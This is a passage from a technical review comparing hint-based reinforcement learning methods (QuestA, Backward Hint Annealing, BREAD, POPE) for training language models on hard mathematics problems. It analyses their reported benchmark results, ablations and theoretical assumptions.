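It is also odd that 25% hints make a difference, because they raised the starting model's accuracy on the 26,041 problems only from 57% to 61%. Li and colleagues treat the problems as similarly difficult with 25% hints and with none, which is why they begin with 50%. The average may hide large effects on a few problems whose key idea falls in the first quarter of the solution. With 25% hints, the number of problems the model never solved fell by 657, about a sixth. Such problems produce almost no training signal without a hint, so a modest change in average difficulty could still give the model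 something new to learn from. The 100 steps with 50% hints may also have changed the model enough for it to make better use of 25% hints later. The ablations do not distinguish between these explanations.

The lead of 2.82 points is unlikely to come from lucky answers on the tests. Four of the five tests have only 30 problems, but with 32 answers per problem, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is at most about 0.9 points. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the paper reports one score for each configuration and doesn't show how much scores vary between runs that differ only in random seed.

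The scores also vary between papers. *KnowRL* tested the same starting model on the same five sets and got 71.7% on OlympiadBench, seven points higher than Li and colleagues, and 58.8% on AIME24, three points lower. A lead of 2.82 points is therefore informative within one paper's evaluation but would mean little across papers.

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) found a smaller benefit from hints in a model that works with images as well as text. Without a hint, the model failed all four attempts on 25.6% of about 8,000 of its RL problems. Adding partial solutions during RL raised its average on OpenCompass, a suite of benchmarks, from 79.41 to 80.13, and its score on the visual mathematics test MathVista by 1.3 points.

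### A last stage without hints

Li and colleagues tried adding a third stage without hints, but left it out because it did not improve the results or make the model's answers longer. QuestA therefore trains only on problems with hints, yet when tested without them, its model does better than one trained only on unhinted problems.

The constant-hint run could improve hint-free performance in only one of the three ways, by carrying over skills practised with hints. Every rollout included half the solution throughout training. The model still gained 7.1 points when tested without hints, almost exactly as much as with plain RL. This is among the clearest evidence for carry-over, and the small training set makes it more impressive.

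Moving to 25% hints made the model find the second quarter of each solution itself. The first quarter was visible at both hint lengths, so the model never had to produce it. If that had left the model dependent on hints, a final stage of training without them should have raised its scores. Scores did not improve, which suggests that little such dependence remained.

The third stage may instead have had little effect because removing a 25% hint hardly changes the difficulty of most of these problems. The model may also have already learned most of what it could from these problems. The result gives no reason to skip unhinted practice when a hint still makes a large difference at the end of training.

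The placement of the hint matters here too. QuestA's model always writes a complete answer, and up to 24,000 tokens gives it plenty of room for the stitching that Qu and colleagues describe. QuestA's success without a final hint-free stage may therefore not carry over to methods such as AdaBack, in which the model only continues from the end of the hint.

### Newly solved problems and other tests

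In preliminary runs, Li and colleagues studied how problem difficulty affects pass@k. They used about 4,000 easy problems, which the starting model solved at least seven times out of eight, and another 4,000 hard ones, which it solved at most once. After 1,000 steps of plain RL on the easy set, pass@k at large k was lower than the starting model's. Plain RL on the hard set raised it, although training was much slower. In this setting, RL could therefore raise pass@k at large k without hints, provided that the training problems were hard enough.

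In the main ablation, plain RL's advantage over the starting model shrank as k grew. QuestA had higher pass@k than plain RL at every k and avoided the decline at large k. Li and colleagues suggest that without hints, the hardest problems stay unlearned, so training concentrates on problems that are becoming easy and the model becomes overconfident. Hints would let the model keep learning from some of the hard problems. The rising entropy in the shortened-hint run is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

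Li and colleagues also list the AIME problems that the model failed in all 32 attempts. After training, the number fell from five to two on AIME24 and from six to three on AIME25. The trained model solved six problems that the starting model had missed, and it still solved every problem that the starting model had solved. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time would fail all 32 attempts about half the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the six. A bigger limitation is that the list omits the model trained with plain RL. Li and colleagues write that the problems would be inaccessible without partial solutions, but the model trained without hints might have solved some or all of them.

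The researchers compared the model's success without hints on the 26,041 original problems before and after training. Before training, the model solved 6,030 of them (23%) no more than once in eight attempts. After QuestA, that group was much smaller, and more problems had high success rates. This confirms that the model can solve problems without hints after practising them with hints. It is weaker evidence about reasoning than the AIME results, because the model had seen many of these problems dozens of times and could have memorised some of the answers.

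Two other experiments used only the first stage, with 50% hints. One replaced the training data with about 60,000 OpenMathReasoning problems that a 72-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in 32 attempts. The average rose from 53.1% to 58.1%, two points less than with the original data. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works across datasets, but neither first-stage model beat plain RL on the original data.

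The other experiment trained a different model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, for 750 steps and raised its average on the same five tests from 36.3% to 42.8%. Its scores outside mathematics rose slightly as well:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 38.5 | 39.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 14.26 | 14.98 |
| Code Contests | 9.07 | 10.1 |
| Codeforces | 8.79 | 8.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.57 | 20.9 |
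| Average | 18.04 | 18.82 |

All five scores rose, but by less than a point on average. There is no plain RL baseline for these results or for the model's gains in mathematics, so neither can be attributed to the hints.

### What the square-root theorem takes for granted

The theory in QuestA compares how many attempts a model needs to find a correct solution with and without a hint. Let δ be a small probability, and suppose the model's correct solutions to a problem have a total probability below δ. After N attempts, the chance of having found none is more than

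$$(1-\delta)^N.$$

If N is 1/δ, the chance of no success in N attempts is about 37%. So when δ is one in ten thousand, there is more than a one-in-three chance that after 10,000 attempts training has received no reward and the model has not changed. This assumes that the algorithm updates the model only when an attempt succeeds, as GRPO does without a drift penalty.

For the hinted version, Li and colleagues use the two-step example described earlier. If the model produces the hint with probability δ′ and completes the solution from it with the same probability, then δ′² is about δ, so δ′ is about √δ. When the hint is supplied, a number of attempts proportional to 1/δ′ is enough.

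The formal statement appears to contain a sign error. It defines δ′ as $\delta^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for some positive ε, which makes δ′² larger than δ. The model would then find a correct solution without a hint more often than the first half of the argument allows. Changing the minus to a plus removes the contradiction and agrees with the paper's informal two-step example. The main idea still holds, because the hinted search then takes only slightly more than the square root of the original number of attempts.

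Finding a solution with a hint is only half of what the theorem claims. It also concludes that after training, the model solves the original problem without the hint at least 99% of the time. The proof gets this from the way it represents the model, as a table with one adjustable number $\theta_{s,q}$ for each pair of a solution s and a question q. The probability of giving solution s is

$$\mu(s \mid q) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,q}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\theta_{s',q}}}.$$

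In this model, a hint is a subset of the possible solutions, and giving the hint restricts the search to that subset. The table has no separate entries for the hinted question.

Suppose a question has 10,000 equally likely answers, one of them correct, and the hint narrows them to 100. About 460 attempts with the hint give a 99% chance of finding the correct answer. The algorithm then increases that answer's number in the table, and a large enough step raises its probability to 99%. The model uses the same number without the hint, so the hint-free success rate also rises to 99% at once.

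If the hinted question has its own column of numbers in the table, the search is just as quick, and the same update makes the model almost always right when given the hint. But the original question's column doesn't change, so without the hint the model still succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The proof works only because the two versions of the question share their parameters, which assumes that everything learned with the hint transfers to the question without it.

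A language model lies somewhere between these two tables. It uses the same weights for both prompts, but the hint changes what those weights compute, so an update that makes a solution likely after one prompt may raise its probability only slightly after the other. The amount of transfer has to be measured, and the constant-hint run is better evidence of it than the theorem. A table also treats every question separately, so training on one question could never improve the answer to another. But the gains on AIME and the other tests all come from questions outside the training set.

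## Backward Hint Annealing: fading hints while keeping unhinted practice

Backward Hint Annealing (BHA) gradually shortens the hints it gives during training, and from the first step it leaves the hint out three times in four. QuestA's model, by contrast, never trains on a problem without a hint. Xie, Lin and Yang (2026) designed BHA in *Mitigating Distribution Sharpening in Math RLVR* to counter distribution sharpening, in which RL makes a model more reliable on some problems while it loses the ability to solve others. They therefore measured pass@2048 as well as pass@1.

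BHA puts the hint at the start of the model's answer, as AdaBack does, and trains only on the tokens that come after it. The rest of training follows DAPO, including removing groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

### Solutions in the student's style

The model has to continue a hint as though it had written it, and may do this poorly if the text is unlike its own. Xie and colleagues therefore have a larger teacher model correct the student's attempts instead of writing solutions from scratch. The untrained student first answers each training question eight times. The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, receives the question and up to four of the longest answers. It is instructed to choose the answer with the clearest structure, right or wrong, and correct it with as few changes as possible. A program checks the final answer. If the teacher fails ten times, the researchers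 remove the question from the training set for every method they compare.

In one training question, a calculator's +, × and ÷ buttons each perform one of the other two operations. It gives 10 for 2 + 3 ÷ 4 and 5 for 4 × 2 ÷ 3, and the task is to find its result for 4 + 3 × 2 ÷ 1. The style-matched solution works through six possible assignments in a numbered list. In the correct one, + multiplies, × divides and ÷ adds, so the answer is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 + 1 = 7. When the teacher wrote a solution without seeing the student's attempts, it put the six assignments in a table. Only two of the six change the function of every button, so both solutions do unnecessary work, which a check of the final answer can't detect.

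The student gave the style-matched hint a higher average log-probability than the unmatched one on 80% of questions. The median difference was small, equivalent to about 13% more probability per token. The style-matched tokens were about twice as probable as those in the teacher's own chain of thought.

### One group through two reductions

BHA sorts the training questions into 100 groups by the length of the teacher's solution. Longer solutions tended to go with harder questions, so length is a rough measure of difficulty. Each group $b$ has its own hint ratio $\tau_b$, which starts at 0.9. For a solution of $|h|$ tokens, the algorithm computes a cutoff $c_0 = \mathrm{round}(\tau_b |h|)$ and shows a random number of tokens between $c_0 - 30$ and $c_0$.

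The algorithm draws 640 questions at a time until it has 512 whose rollouts include both successes and failures. Each question loses its hint with 75% probability, and this applies to all eight of its rollouts. After each draw, the algorithm averages the success rates of the group's hinted questions. If the average is at least 0.637, it reduces the ratio:

$$\tau_b \leftarrow \max(\tau_b - 0.05,\; 0).$$

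Otherwise the ratio stays the same. An invented group of questions with 400-token solutions might go like this:

| Draw | Hint ratio | Tokens shown | Correct out of 8, for each hinted question | Average | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 330–360 | 7, 5 | 75% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 310–340 | 4 | 50% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 310–340 | no hinted questions | – | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 310–340 | 8, 6, 3 | 71% | 0.80 |

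In the fourth draw, the question with eight correct attempts counts toward the average, although DAPO then discards it from the update. The group's unhinted questions don't affect the ratio. After the second reduction, the hints are 290 to 320 tokens long, which overlaps with the previous range. The overlap makes the change more gradual, but only for solutions of up to 600 tokens, because 5% of a longer solution exceeds the 30-token window. A group needs 18 reductions to go from a ratio of 0.9 to no hint.

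The threshold is 0.5 plus a margin of 0.137, which should keep a lucky draw from shortening hints too early. Xie and colleagues calculate the margin as if each group's average came from about 51 attempts (6.4 questions with eight attempts each). But only a quarter of those questions have hints, so the average comes from about 13 attempts, for which the same formula gives a threshold of 0.774. If a group has one hinted question in a draw and the model's true success rate on it is 50%, the group passes the actual threshold 14% of the time. As in AdaBack, a lucky draw has a lasting effect because the hint ratio never rises again, but here it affects a whole group of questions.

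The average can also hide large differences between questions in a group. If the model always solves two-thirds of the hinted questions and never solves the rest, the group passes, and the hints shrink even for the questions the model never solves.

BHA also collects hints from the model. When an unhinted attempt is correct, the solution joins that question's pool, which holds the latest five. Each time the question gets a hint, the algorithm takes it from a random solution in the pool. A single unhinted group with five correct answers is enough to push out the teacher's solution. The pool probably matters most for questions the model has solved once or twice, where hints can come from either the model or the teacher.

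### Two counts of unsolved questions

When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO alone, 39.7% of the training questions stayed unsolved throughout. With BHA, fewer than 5% of the questions that received hints stayed unsolved. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the model had to solve questions unaided under DAPO, but the BHA figure counts a question as solved even if the hint supplied up to 90% of a correct solution. A model could reach the lower figure by completing long hints without getting any better at solving whole problems.

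A fairer comparison in the paper's appendix covers all questions drawn in the first quarter of training, with and without hints. The unsolved share was 63.5% with DAPO, 56.1% with BHA, and 47.9% in a BHA run that gave hints to half the questions instead of a quarter.

These numbers also suggest that early hinted attempts often failed. If the BHA runs left unhinted questions unsolved as often as DAPO did, they must also have left about a third of the hinted questions unsolved (34% in the first run and 32% in the second). The figure of under 5% may therefore count only questions the model never solved on any hinted visit, or describe a later part of training.

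Hints made sampling more efficient. In the first quarter of training, DAPO needed an average of 3.27 draws of 640 questions to fill a batch, while BHA needed 2.33, or 29% fewer. All methods trained for the same number of steps, so BHA generated fewer rollouts than DAPO during this period.

### Single answers and coverage

The main tests are AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, each with 30 problems, and the model gets no hints on them. Each cell below gives pass@1 and pass@2048 as percentages, followed in brackets by the number of problems solved at least once in 2,048 attempts. The Llama model is the instruction-tuned version, because the base version produced too few correct answers for RL.

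| Model | Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AIME26 | Solved, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | None | 3.3 / 76.7 (23) | 3.0 / 63.3 (19) | 1.8 / 70.0 (21) | 63 |
| | SFT on the hints | 2.4 / 76.7 (23) | 1.5 / 70.0 (21) | 2.3 / 70.0 (21) | 65 |
| | DAPO | 11.4 / 66.7 (20) | 7.3 / 66.7 (20) | 5.8 / 63.3 (19) | 59 |
| | BHA | 13.2 / 70.0 (21) | 8.9 / 73.3 (22) | 7.4 / 73.3 (22) | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | None | 0.9 / 70.0 (21) | 0.1 / 56.7 (17) | 0.3 / 70.0 (21) | 59 |
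| | DAPO | 2.6 / 43.3 (13) | 0.0 / 23.3 (7) | 0.3 / 20.0 (6) | 26 |
| | BHA | 2.4 / 56.7 (17) | 0.1 / 26.7 (8) | 0.6 / 23.3 (7) | 32 |

On Qwen, BHA raised average pass@1 from 2.7% to 9.8%, while DAPO reached 8.2%. Hints therefore account for slightly under a quarter of the gain, close to their share in QuestA. BHA's lead of 1.6 to 1.8 points over DAPO is about half a problem per exam.

At pass@2048, BHA solved one more problem than DAPO on AIME24, two more on AIME25 and three more on AIME26. Compared with the untrained model, it solved two fewer on AIME24, three more on AIME25 and one more on AIME26. BHA therefore solved at least three AIME25 problems that the untrained model had failed in all 2,048 attempts.

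The untrained model might have solved these problems with more attempts, as with the AIME problems that QuestA's model newly solved. The paper reports only one run of each method, and some of the successes may be lucky guesses. The difference of two problems in 90 between BHA and the untrained model is too small to show that training widened coverage overall. BHA's six-problem lead over DAPO is more persuasive, especially since BHA leads on all three exams.

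Supervised training on the teacher's solutions also covered 65 problems, but its average pass@1 was only 2.1%. The model trained with BHA covers no more problems than this, but it solves problems much more often in a single attempt.

On Llama, RL sharply reduced coverage with or without hints. The model solved 59 problems before training and 26 after DAPO. BHA's hints prevented six of those 33 losses, four of them on AIME24, so the model solved 32 problems after BHA. Average pass@1 was about 1% with either method, so training brought almost no gain in accuracy.

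The sampling settings may exaggerate these losses. Xie and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, but more varied samples help when k is large. If RL had made the Llama model's answers less varied, a higher temperature might have recovered some of the missing problems.

On five other mathematics sets, BHA's pass@1 with Qwen was 0.2 to 1.8 points above DAPO's. Its pass@8 was higher on four but five points lower on AMC23, a set of problems from another American competition. On MATH500, pass@8 was 72.2% for the untrained model, 67.6% for BHA and 65.2% for DAPO, so hints reduced the loss of coverage there but did not eliminate it.

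### One schedule for all, or a search for each problem

Xie and colleagues also tried lowering the hint ratio linearly, with the same ratio for every question. As the ratio fell, the share of unsolved questions rose and test scores levelled off, because harder questions lost their hints too soon. They give no final scores for this run. *ADHint* (2025) similarly objects that a shared ratio makes some hinted attempts much harder than others, which makes training unstable. UFT's schedule has this weakness too.

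*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and searches for a suitable hint on each problem. It first samples eight attempts without a hint. If any of them succeeds, it trains on that group. If all fail, it divides the expert solution into ten parts and shows the first five. It then shows more if every attempt with that hint fails, or less if every attempt succeeds, until a group contains both successes and failures.

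In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 64.7% on NuminaMath-CoT, a large mathematics collection, after training with BREAD, compared with 47.5% after plain GRPO and 53.7% after supervised training followed by GRPO. They also collected 500 problems that a fine-tuned model had failed three times, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. Accuracy on the test problems rose clearly with BREAD and barely improved with the other methods. Three failures don't show that a model can't solve a problem, but the gain on unseen problems means that the model trained with BREAD learned more than the training answers.

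Xie and colleagues added their style-matched hints and DAPO's filtering to BREAD, then compared it with BHA on Qwen. They also built a variant, Hint-Limited Search, which looks for the shortest hint that produces both successes and failures, with a limit on hint length that falls to zero during training.

| Method | Average pass@1 | Solved on AIME24, 25 and 26 | Total | Draws per batch, early in training |
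|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 8.2 | 20, 20, 19 | 59 | 3.27 |
| BREAD | 8.4 | 20, 21, 20 | 61 | 3.15 |
| Hint-Limited Search | 9.5 | 18, 22, 20 | 60 | 6.19 |
| BHA | 9.8 | 21, 22, 22 | 65 | 2.33 |

BREAD left only 8.3% of questions unsolved early in training, far fewer than BHA, but its hint-free accuracy later stopped improving. Xie and colleagues attribute this to hints that stayed too long. BREAD's search rule makes this likely. Suppose a problem fails without a hint but gives mixed results when anywhere from 20% to 50% of the solution is shown. The search starts at 50% and stops there, so the model keeps getting the longer hint until it solves the problem unaided.

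Hint-Limited Search almost matched BHA's pass@1 but needed more than 2.5 times as many draws per batch. Adjusting hints by group may therefore help mainly by reducing the number of draws. BHA's larger lead in coverage can't be attributed to the schedule alone, because neither search method randomly leaves out hints as BHA does.

### What style matching adds

To measure the effect of style, Xie and colleagues repeated BHA with solutions that the teacher had written without seeing the student's attempts. On Qwen, average pass@1 was 9.6%, almost the same as with matched hints, but the model solved only 59 of the 90 problems instead of 65, two fewer on each exam. This was the same number as with DAPO. Hints in either style therefore improved pass@1 on this model, but only matched hints helped it solve more problems than DAPO did.

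Llama, by contrast, solved 33 problems with unmatched hints and 32 with matched ones, both above DAPO's 26. Matching the hints gained two problems on AIME24 but lost three on AIME25.

Any effect on Qwen probably arises because continuing unfamiliar text gives the model practice in situations it will rarely reach by itself. But a 13% difference in probability per token seems small for a loss of six problems, and with only one run per condition, the loss could easily be due to chance.

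Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which a hint helps without resembling the student's writing. The expert moves toward a goal in jumps of two or more positions, while the student can move only one at a time. The student learns nothing from imitating those jumps, but starting from positions the expert reached helps because it can then find its own small steps to the goal. The example assumes that the student can continue equally well from any position, which Xie and colleagues doubt is true of language models.

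Style differences can cause more direct harm when a method also trains on the hint tokens. In *ADHint*, such training made the model's output much less varied, and its unhinted answers quickly became about as long as its hinted ones. BHA avoids this by training only on the tokens after the hint.

### How much practice without hints

The appendix gives final scores for five shares of unhinted questions on Qwen, in the same format as before:

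| Share without a hint | AIME24 | AIME25 | AIME26 | Solved, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7 / 73.3 (22) | 4.8 / 60.0 (18) | 5.7 / 73.3 (22) | 62 |
| 25% | 12.3 / 70.0 (21) | 7.7 / 66.7 (20) | 5.4 / 70.0 (21) | 62 |
| 50% | 13.1 / 76.7 (23) | 8.7 / 66.7 (20) | 6.5 / 66.7 (20) | 63 |
| 75% (BHA's default) | 13.2 / 70.0 (21) | 8.9 / 73.3 (22) | 7.4 / 73.3 (22) | 65 |
| 100% (DAPO) | 11.4 / 66.7 (20) | 7.3 / 66.7 (20) | 5.8 / 63.3 (19) | 59 |

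When BHA was trained without deliberate unhinted practice, its average pass@1 was 6.4%, below DAPO's 8.2%, even though its hints could still shrink. QuestA's hints stayed constant and did not cause this harm. Hint placement may explain the difference, because without deliberate unhinted practice, BHA's model, unlike QuestA's, doesn't practice starting a solution until its hints have disappeared.

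Every run with hints solved more problems than DAPO, including the one without deliberate unhinted practice. In these runs, the models also needed unhinted practice to answer well in a single attempt.

The unhinted share affects hints as well as practice. Only unhinted attempts add solutions to the hint pool, so at 0% the model never receives its own solutions as hints. A larger share also leaves fewer hinted questions in each group's average, which makes lucky hint reductions more common. The paper mentions no separate validation set, so if Xie and colleagues chose 75% using these same exams, the main results somewhat overstate BHA's performance. At 50%, its lead over DAPO would be four problems instead of six.

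In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also got the best results with a moderate share, leaving out half of the hints. Their hints are short strategy names, such as "Pythagorean theorem". They decide whether to include a hint separately for each rollout, so one group can contain both hinted and unhinted attempts. BHA makes one choice for the whole group, which prevents attempts from earning a higher advantage just because they had a hint.

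In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) tested directly for reliance on hints. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with half the solution in the question, then tested it on its training questions. Removing the hint lowered pass@8 by 27%, compared with 11% for a 4-billion-parameter model. They interpret the drop as heavy reliance on hints, but an untrained model would also do worse without half the solution. Measuring the untrained model's drop would show how much of the trained model's drop came from training.

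Unhinted practice doesn't guarantee that the model learns what the hint supplied. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the hint was a written-out setup of the problem, and the chance of receiving it fell steadily from 100% to zero over 60 training steps. Hinted attempts did better early in training, but the final model scored only 0.09 points higher than one trained without the hint (95% interval from −1.38 to 1.75).

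The paper also examined 59 problems where the hint had turned failure into success. Correct answers written with the hint established 62 of 68 disputed claims about the problem, while correct answers written late in training without it established 12 of 57. The model could therefore earn the reward without reproducing the hint's reasoning, so unhinted practice created little training pressure to learn that reasoning.

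## POPE: a short hint that is never shortened

Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) chooses one short hint for each problem before training and never changes it. Half of the model's practice on these problems includes the hint. Qu and colleagues, who developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that models that reason at length don't need a schedule like AdaBack's because they often return to earlier steps unprompted. They did not test POPE with shrinking hints, so their experiments can show whether a model improves with fixed hints, but not whether shortening them would help it improve more.

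### Choosing the hint

To find hard problems, the researchers searched three mathematics collections for ones that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. For each problem, they tried hints of several evenly spaced lengths and chose the shortest one that led the model to a correct answer. If none did, they used a random hint covering less than a quarter of the solution.

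The prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and an instruction to work out which steps are already given and continue from there. Training uses GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The model also practises the problem without the hint, so its improvement on the unhinted problem can't all be credited to what it learned from hinted attempts.

The hint probably influences training less over time, even though its length stays the same. Once the model always succeeds with the hint, all eight rewards are equal and the hinted version of the problem no longer changes the model. The unhinted version still does, as long as some attempts succeed and others fail.

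Like AdaBack, POPE looks for the shortest useful hint, but it does so before training rather than during it. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the paper submitted anonymously to ICLR 2026, compared three ways of setting the hint's length. In that version, POPE used the shortest hint that gave the model a success rate of at least 30% over 16 attempts. These hints worked best overall. Hints of random length did about as well on the training problems and AIME 2025, but worse on HMMT 2025 and on hard problems held out of training. When every hint covered the first quarter of the solution, the share of unsolved problems fell no faster than with plain RL. The researchers suspect that these hints made some problems much easier than others, so training concentrated on the easy ones.

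### Exploring without a hint

Qu and colleagues first tried to make the model explore more without showing it any of the solution. They tried a standard method called an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping next-token predictions varied. The model solved about the same share of problems within eight attempts as it did with plain RL, and its entropy rose out of control early in training and never came back down.

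They also loosened GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. DAPO raises this limit because rare correct solutions contain many unlikely tokens, and a higher limit should help the model learn from them. On the hard problems, however, loosening the clipping also increased entropy without helping the model solve more of them.

The researchers' explanation is that one update can't make a rare solution likely. The update mainly moves probability from the model's usual tokens to words such as "Wait" and "maybe", after which the reasoning could go in many directions. This makes the next attempts more random, and the effect builds up over training. The runs were very sensitive to the clipping threshold, so a better setting may exist.

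Another method trains the model directly on pass@k, rewarding it for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If c of n attempts are correct, each correct one earns k/n and each incorrect one earns

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that k−1 of the other attempts, drawn at random, include at least one correct attempt. If every attempt fails, this chance is zero for all of them, so the model can't learn anything from a failed group with this method either.

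Performance fell as k increased. Qu and colleagues argue that giving incorrect attempts part of the reward narrows the gap between them and the correct ones. By the formula above, whether the gap narrows depends on how many attempts succeed. With four successes in eight attempts, it falls from 0.125 at k = 1 to about 0.11 at k = 2. With a single success, which is more typical of a hard problem, it widens from 0.125 at k = 1 to about 0.29 at k = 4. It then shrinks to zero at k = 8, where every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the success. A narrower gap therefore can't explain poor results at k = 4 on problems where only one attempt in eight succeeds.

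### When easy problems get in the way

The POPE paper tested whether easier problems can teach skills that help with hard ones when the hard ones provide too few rewards. It combined 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first than when training on hard problems alone, but levelled off at a lower score. When the easier problems were ones the model solved 60% of the time, even more of the hard problems remained unsolved.

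They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier RL research. Problems that the model sometimes solves produce most of the updates, while a hard problem produces none until an attempt succeeds. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes it more confident in its usual approach to easy problems can do the same on hard problems, where that approach fails. The model then explores less on the hard problems, where it needs to explore.

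The earlier version of the paper reports a pattern in ordinary training runs that fits this account. The share of problems left unsolved fell at first and then rose, and after about 150 steps the unsolved problems included some that the untrained model could solve. Over the same period, the number of other problems that the model solved on every attempt kept rising.

To study interference more closely, Qu and colleagues trained a model on just one hard problem and one easy problem. They measured the problems' similarity by comparing numerical representations of their texts. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model earned no reward until it solved the problem by chance, after which it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower. The paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether adding a related easy problem made learning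 faster or slower than training on the hard problem alone. Adding a hinted version of the hard problem helped the most and also reduced the number of rollouts the model needed.

The researchers chose the easy problems and the hinted version to have similar success rates before training, so the hinted version didn't help simply by being easier. Practising the rest of the same problem must have been useful in itself.

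The experiment illustrates interference well but is weak evidence of its size, because the result depends heavily on when the first success happens. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the waiting time for the first one has a standard deviation about as large as its average, so one lucky or unlucky run could change the comparison considerably.

### Hard problems, AIME and HMMT

For the main comparison, the researchers trained on the hard problems alone, with 256 easy ones added, or with about 1,000 easy ones added. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 as percentages, measured without hints and with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The hard problems tested are the same ones used in training.

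| Training problems | Method | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Hard only | Plain RL | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| | POPE | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard + 256 easy | Plain RL | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| | POPE | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
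| Hard + 1,000 easy | Plain RL | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| | POPE | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

Plain RL did surprisingly well on problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. When training used only hard problems, plain RL achieved 87% of POPE's gain in pass@1 and 73% of its gain in pass@16. The starting model's 0.6% success rate may explain this. At that rate, a problem has an almost even chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, so the model could probably already solve many of these problems, but only rarely.

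The hints mattered more when training included easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the mix, pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.2% after plain RL and 14.0% after POPE. Some of this difference may come from extra practice on hard problems, because POPE adds a second version of each one. If training drew problems in proportion to their numbers, hard problems made up about 20% of practice in the plain RL run and 34% with POPE. A plain RL run that included every hard problem twice would have controlled for this.

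Interference also seems to have affected reliability more than coverage. Increasing the number of easy problems from 256 to 1,000 lowered plain RL's pass@1 on the hard problems from 8.2% to 2.2%, but its pass@16 stayed at about 24% or 25%.

On AIME 2025, the easy problems helped far more than the hints did. Adding 1,000 of them raised plain RL's pass@1 by 12.3 points, and using POPE as well added only 0.1. POPE's lead in pass@1 was larger but inconsistent on HMMT 2025, which is generally harder. The lead was 6.8 points without easy problems, 0.9 with 256 and 3.4 with 1,000. HMMT has 30 problems, so 3.4 points is about one problem per attempt at the exam.

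Qu and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate the complete solutions, which lowered AIME pass@1 from 48.1% to 33.9%. In a milder version, the model was trained to imitate the hint followed by one of its own successful continuations. This raised pass@1 on the hard problems to 5.1%, well below POPE's 15.5%, and lowered the AIME score to 38.1%. The hints were the same as POPE's, so their content can't explain POPE's advantage.

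In the earlier version's experiments, this milder form of imitation followed by RL beat POPE on the training problems, but POPE did better on held-out hard problems. Its improvement on those held-out problems can't have come from memorising answers.

### Why practice with the hint helps without it

POPE never trains the model to write the hint, yet the model improves on unhinted problems. Qu and colleagues explain this by dividing a hard problem into reaching a promising point in the reasoning and finishing from there. With the hint, the model practises finishing. Its unhinted attempts then succeed more often, as in the ten-step example, and each success reinforces the steps that led to the promising point.

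The researchers argue that for this to work, the model only needs to reach a point similar to a promising one by itself. Two points are similar if the model's internal states are nearly the same, which can happen even when the texts leading to them are different. In stitching, described earlier, the model works through the hint again in its own words and passes through states that it could also reach without the hint. Training rewards what it does in those states, and what the model learns there still applies when it reaches similar states alone.

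To test this, they trained another model with an instruction to use the partial solution silently, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, and to begin with the next step. This model solved more problems with the hint than the model trained with the original instruction, but had a lower pass@32 without it. The paper plots both differences without stating their size. Both are in the direction the explanation predicts, because a model that doesn't revisit the hint should pass through fewer states that it could also reach without the hint.

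The new instruction could have lowered the unhinted score in two other ways, even if overlapping states played no part. It taught the model to skip steps that it would need to write when working alone. It also made the hinted problems easier, so groups in which every attempt succeeded, which provide no training signal, may have become common sooner. A more direct test would measure how much each hinted attempt revisits the hint, then check whether attempts that revisit it more lead to greater improvement without the hint.

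A worked example shows what carried over. In the problem, positive numbers $a_1$ to $a_n$ stand in a circle, with n at least 4k. Each number is divided by the square root of the sum of its own square and the squares of the next k numbers. The task is to find the smallest value that the sum of the n resulting terms can never exceed.

The hint is to set $a_i = x^{i-1}$ for a small positive x. Each number is then much smaller than the one before it. As x shrinks, the first n−k terms approach 1 and the last k approach 0, so the sum approaches n−k.

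Working without the hint, the model trained with the original instruction considered making the numbers after $a_i$ very small and found that the circle prevents this from working everywhere. That is the idea behind the hint, although the model never wrote the sequence $x^{i-1}$. The model trained to use hints silently made all the numbers equal instead, which gives $n/\sqrt{k+1}$. The difference fits the explanation, but a model could easily arrive at making the later numbers small without having learned it from a hint.

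### Training only on hinted problems

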